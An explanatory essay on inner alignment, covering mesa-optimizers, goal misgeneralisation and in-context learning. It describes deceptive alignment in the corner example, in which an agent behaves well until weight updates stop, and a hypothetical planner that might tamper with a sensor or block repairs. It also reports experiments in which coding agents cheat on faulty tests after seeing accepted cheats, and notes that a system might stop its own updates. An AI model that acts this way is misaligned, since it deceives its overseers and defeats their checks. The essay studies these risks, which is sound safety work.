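Alignment researchers have several worries about networks that adapt with frozen weights. A learned learning algorithm might have a goal of its own, the model might acquire abilities that nobody tested, or its good behaviour might wear off partway through a task. These worries are easy to confuse, but a network can have one of these problems without the others.

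### An optimizer that training produces

The worry about goals has the most developed theory. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. If the outer learner produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective its search uses is its mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it.

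Developers choose the outer learner's objective but not the mesa-objective, because training keeps whatever led to good scores. This creates a second alignment problem. Outer alignment means giving the outer learner an objective that matches what the developers want, and inner alignment means getting the mesa-objective to match the outer learner's. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where it earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door is red. An agent that searches for routes to red things earns the full reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

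A planner might also take its own training into account. In another example from the same paper, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. The outer learner updates the weights only after each of the first two episodes, and if the agent goes to B in either one, the update changes its objective to A. If the agent knows this, its best plan is to go to A twice and then to B three times. If it went to B straight away, it would get there only once. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It requires an objective that extends across weight updates, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the updates will stop.

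The paper defines an optimizer by its internal structure, so we can't tell from scores alone whether the recurrent agents of 2016 are optimizers, although the paper describes them as the closest existing case.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when training would favour an inner optimizer. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose the outer learner can supply $P$ bits in total, and the agent will face $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. If the outer learner tunes a response to each one separately, every situation gets $P/N$ bits. It can also spend $f(x)$ bits on an inner optimizer that supplies $x$ bits afresh in every situation. The best choice is

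$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

This example assumes that $P$ is 10,000 and that building an inner optimizer of $x$ bits takes $x^2$ bits. The last two columns give the bits available in each situation.

| Kinds of situation | Best $x$ | With the inner optimizer | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

An inner optimizer is hardly worth building for ten kinds of situation, but with 200, the outer learner should put all its optimization into building one. This fits the finding that networks trained on more varied tasks adapt better to new ones. However, the formula doesn't require the inner bits to come from search. A network that counts wins also narrows down its options afresh in every bandit task, so the model explains inner adaptation better than it predicts inner planners.

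### Search and control

Abram Demski thought that a definition based on search might leave out systems that matter. A search-like system looks through possibilities and selects one. A control system, such as a thermostat, a living organism or a guided missile, acts at each moment to get closer to its target and can't take back a move to try another. The recurrent agents might well be controllers. For instance, Wichers's rule of usually picking the recent winner steers towards reward without comparing plans.

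Demski saw some reason to single out search. A system that searches could model the world, including the people and the process that train it, and plan around them, as the agent in the corner example does. Search might also be easier to rule out in theory, because a faster network could store the answers a search would find. But Demski noted that a network that acts exactly as a search aimed at the wrong goal would is just as worrying, even if it never searches.

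A thermostat isn't much of a danger, but other control processes might be. Demski's example was an inner RL process, which can adapt to new situations and produce clever, novel behaviour whether or not it looks ahead.

Demski also asked why training would build an RL process inside an agent already being trained by one, and thought of two reasons. The outer rewards might be so sparse that an inner process with its own, more frequent reward signal would learn faster. Or the outer learner's learning rate might be too slow or inflexible for the task, which Demski thought more likely. The difference matters for alignment because an inner process with its own reward signal has something close to its own objective, which may not match the outer one, whereas a process that only learns faster from the real rewards has less room to diverge from the outer objective. Wang and colleagues' bandit agents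 evidently relied on the real reward rather than a substitute, since they played at chance without it.

It is also unclear what counts as search. In a later exchange, one alignment researcher used the word for any general process that takes in a problem and returns a good solution. Another used it only for processes that evaluate many candidates, as gradient descent does. By the second definition, people don't search much, since they may consider only a few dozen possibilities for a hard problem. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, doesn't search at all by that definition because it considers no candidates.

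Under the narrower definition, a network that fits a line to its context by repeated gradient steps contains a search, while one that finds the same line by elimination does not. This difference seems unlikely to matter for safety, because both networks make the squared error on the examples small and neither can act on the world to make it smaller. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

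During the discussion, Demski first described the emergence of inner learning algorithms as significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common, then reduced this to a small amount of evidence after Shah's criticism. But Demski also came to think inner alignment problems much more probable than before, because Demski saw no reason why systems would stop moving along the spectrum from recognising familiar tasks to learning new ones. Demski had previously thought of these problems as something like a freak event.

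### Goals, abilities and values

We can't infer a system's goals from its place on that spectrum. An agent that searches for routes to red things can have the wrong goal even if it learns nothing during an episode, while the coin predictor adapts but has no goal. The criterion that matters for the worry about goals is whether a network has an objective of its own. A network that meets this criterion could be dangerous even if it fails the other three.

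For untested abilities, the important question is how far a model can adapt beyond its training tasks. If it can only recognise tasks already stored in its weights, developers could in principle find out before release what it can do. If it can learn new tasks from its context, its later behaviour depends much less on the training data, which leaves more room for it to do something unintended competently. For example, a tester who tried the CL-bench tasks without the documents would have concluded that models could do almost none of them.

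One participant in the 2020 discussion added that limiting a system to familiar tasks might not help much. If developers misjudge how broadly the system applies what it has stored, they will misjudge its abilities too.

A shift in values within a context requires even less. Only a weaker form of the first criterion applies, in which behaviour must change while the weights stay fixed but doesn't have to improve. For example, a model that becomes ruder over a long conversation has adapted to its context without necessarily getting better at anything.

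The remaining criterion, a separate update rule, affects how such a shift can be corrected. When an RL agent receives a penalty during training, the outer learner makes the penalised action less likely. Developers can't assume that a penalty recorded in the context will have the same effect, because the agent may adapt to its context by a different rule.

### Shah's view

Rohin Shah doubts that researchers should care so much about what happens inside a system. Shah found it unclear why people reserved the term "mesa-optimization" for general learning algorithms, especially ones that search. Shah also regretted that they treated it as separate from the broader problem of systems whose abilities carry over to new situations but whose objectives do not. Shah argued that any generally intelligent system must be able to learn quickly. So if "mesa-optimizer" covers everything that adapts, every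 such system trained by deep RL will be one, and experiments can provide little evidence for or against that. Shah thought there was no sharp boundary between a good conditional model and a general learner, comparing them to warm and hot water rather than water and ice.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) defines the problem by behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system trained on a correctly specified objective competently pursues an undesired goal in new situations. This can happen with or without explicit search.

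*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralisation with capability misgeneralisation, in which a system becomes incompetent in new situations. The usual remedies for incompetence can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. Suppose an agent plans using a model of its surroundings and a biased learned reward model. Improving the model of its surroundings then helps it pursue the wrong thing more effectively. The paper's position falls between Shah's and that of Hubinger and colleagues. It refers to goals inside the network, but it counts learned representations that only function as a reward model.

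### A light on the wrong arm

An invented example shows a limit of Shah's argument. A recurrent network trains on two-armed bandits in which each arm has a light. During training, an arm's light flashes exactly when that arm pays. One possible network counts payouts and another counts flashes, and both estimate an arm's value as (count + 1)/(pulls + 2). The two counts never differ in training, so the networks make the same choices and earn the same rewards. Those rewards therefore give the outer learner no basis for selecting the network that counts payouts.

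After training, with the weights frozen, someone connects the lights to the wrong arms. Arm A pays on 80% of pulls and arm B on 20%, but A's light now flashes on 20% of pulls and B's on 80%. After ten typical pulls of each arm, the networks choose different arms.

| | Count for A | Count for B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that counts payouts | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | A |
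| Network that counts flashes | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | B |

Over the next 100 pulls, the first network earns about 80 and the second about 20, while random play would earn 50. The second network does worse than random play because it adapts well. If someone then swapped the lights back, the second network would gradually return to A.

We could say that this network has learned which arm flashes more, or that it conditions on the flashes, using a prior in which a flash always means a payout. Both descriptions are correct, and both predict earnings of 20. Under either one, the remedy is to include training episodes in which the flashes don't match the payouts. So for this failure, Shah is right that it makes no difference whether the network contains a learner.

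A network that only counts can choose A or B, and at worst it scores poorly on the bandit. A network that could plan and had flashes as its objective could also search for ways to produce them that never came up in training. In a room with other equipment, for example, it might shine a torch at the sensor or stop people from repairing the wiring. A tester who had checked both arms would not have anticipated this. An internal objective is therefore worth looking for, even though a network can go badly wrong without one.

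### Following a bad guide

Something very like the flashing light has happened in a trained agent. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained an agent with an LSTM memory to move around a simulated landscape and visit coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes between episodes, and the agent isn't told it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the right sphere and −1 for entering a wrong one. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order is correct one time in 12. During parts of training, the agent can follow a scripted expert that knows the order.

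The agent adapts with frozen weights. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), describes the network as having fixed weights when it picks up a route it has never seen. Every task has two equally good routes, one the reverse of the other, and the agent consistently takes the one the expert shows it. It must therefore be getting the route from the expert. To measure how much an agent gains this way, the researchers used

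$$\text{CT}=\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

where $E$ is the expert's score and the three $A$s are the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, never appears, or leaves halfway through. An agent that can only follow gets 0.75, because it earns nothing once the expert has gone. One that remembers the route gets 1, and one that ignores the expert gets 0.

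In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah's team gave the agent a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner and collected repeated penalties. It could still navigate the landscape, so its abilities had carried over to the new situation, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. During training, following the partner had meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

The agent could observe the penalties, so if it had learned a general inner RL algorithm, it should have stopped following. It had learned a narrower skill, picking up a route from a partner, and it applied that skill even when following the partner led to penalties. A more capable inner learner would have been safer here.

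Bhoopchand and colleagues saw such a learner develop in a simpler setting, with four spheres on open ground. The agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route. With more training, it began to test different orders by itself, and its CT fell back towards 0 while its score continued to rise. That agent would presumably be harder to mislead. Better inner learning can therefore correct a goal that generalised badly if it learns from the real reward, whereas it would only have made the network that counts flashes go wrong faster.

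The same thing can happen when the examples are in a prompt. In another case from *Goal Misgeneralization*, a language model was shown dialogues that evaluated expressions such as $x+y-3$ by asking for any unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. When an expression had none, the model still asked a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was, before it answered. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". This can happen even if neither the outer learner nor an inner objective is at fault, because a few examples seldom determine a single rule.

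### Cheating learned from teammates

A harmless extra question falls short of a shift in values. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the context can change whether a model follows its rules. The experiments used released models with fixed weights, so all the changes within an experiment came from the context.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so any correct program would fail that test. The instructions told the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could also read a file showing what their teammates had submitted. In one experiment, Vaid varied how many of those submissions were cheats that the automatic check had accepted. The table gives the percentage of agents that then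 cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

A single example produced most of the change. The 44% in the first row has a different cause, since only 7% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions that told the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen a cheat.

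It is harder to say whether the agents' values changed. An agent might always have aimed at whatever the checkers accept, in which case the context changed only its beliefs about what that was. The agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning, and when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed it, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high, which suggests that the cheat also helped simply by showing the agents a method that worked. The practical result is the same either way for someone relying on the code, because the agents broke a rule that was in their instructions throughout.

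Agents' responses to rejected cheats suggest that the context doesn't act like the outer learner. An RL algorithm would normally make an action less likely after a rejection, but seeing rejected cheats seems to have made agents more likely to cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. The figure for agents working alone was 7%, although it comes from a different experiment. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In a team whose record carried no labels, one warning in the chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 out of 84 to 18. When the record had marked the cheat as accepted, though, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

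The change in behaviour also carried over to a new problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, even though they could no longer see any teammate's work, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier submissions. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was labelled "accepted", cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The shift is real, but it seems fragile and depends heavily on the details of the context.

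Whether a model copies cheats from its context also depends on its weights. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. A model that can learn from context therefore doesn't necessarily copy whatever it finds there. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why models behave differently, but tested only one Anthropic model. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

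These results don't show an inner optimizer. The agents weren't acquiring a new ability, since they could already write the cheats. But a developer who tested gpt-4.1 or gpt-5.6-terra only with honest or empty records would have seen much less cheating than a team using those models might see.

### When deployed models update their weights

So far, the weights have stayed fixed after training, so a developer can undo any inner adaptation by clearing the context. Some newer designs change weights during use. Titans, which researchers at Google published at the end of 2024, has a memory module that stores a surprising input by taking a small gradient step on its own weights. The designers choose the error that the step reduces, while ordinary training determines what the module stores and how quickly it forgets. The largest version they tested had 760 million parameters, small by the standards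 of current language models.

When a model has a memory whose weights change within a single input, under a rule tuned by earlier training, the line between outer learner and inner adaptation no longer matches the line between weights and activations. The two processes are still distinct because the outer learner shaped the inner adaptation.

New, untested skills could build up over months instead of ending with the conversation, and Byrnes's argument that frozen weights limit how far new concepts can build on each other would no longer apply. If each customer's copy learns separately, a test of the released model covers only the common starting point. The model's internal concepts could also drift. Suppose training has taught a model to refuse requests that it represents as harmful. If later learning changes how it represents a particular kind of request, the model may not refuse it, even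 though its tendency to refuse requests it represents as harmful is unchanged.

Shifts in values could also become harder to undo. In Vaid's experiments, replacing the agent removed most of the carry-over, even when the new agent could read the old one's notes. A replacement that inherited updated weights might inherit the habit too. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would produce lasting misalignment if it got into a shared memory or a training set. Developers could still restore an earlier copy of the weights, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong, and they would lose everything useful the model had learned since that copy was made.

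However, an outer learner that keeps running can correct an inner process that has stopped working well, which is impossible with frozen weights. A participant in the 2020 discussion made this point about the brain, where the slow process seems to adjust within days. On this view, the worst mismatches arise when the outer process is extremely slow, as evolution is compared with a human lifetime.

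An example in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows the limits of such correction. An agent that never stopped updating its weights earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. The forest stayed healthy while the agent was clumsy, but once the agent became skilled, it cut down every tree. The outer learner eventually corrected this behaviour, and the agent learned to leave enough trees standing, but only after a long period with almost no reward.

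Continued updates would also change the incentives in the corner example. If a visit to B in any episode turned the agent's objective into A, the agent could reach B only once, no matter when it went, so it would gain nothing by behaving well at first. This assumes that the updates push towards the developers' objective, but a rule that stores whatever is surprising does not do that. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a system might find a way to stop the updates. A memory that lasts across episodes adds a further risk, because a misaligned system could use it to work out what training rewards before the updates have corrected its goal.
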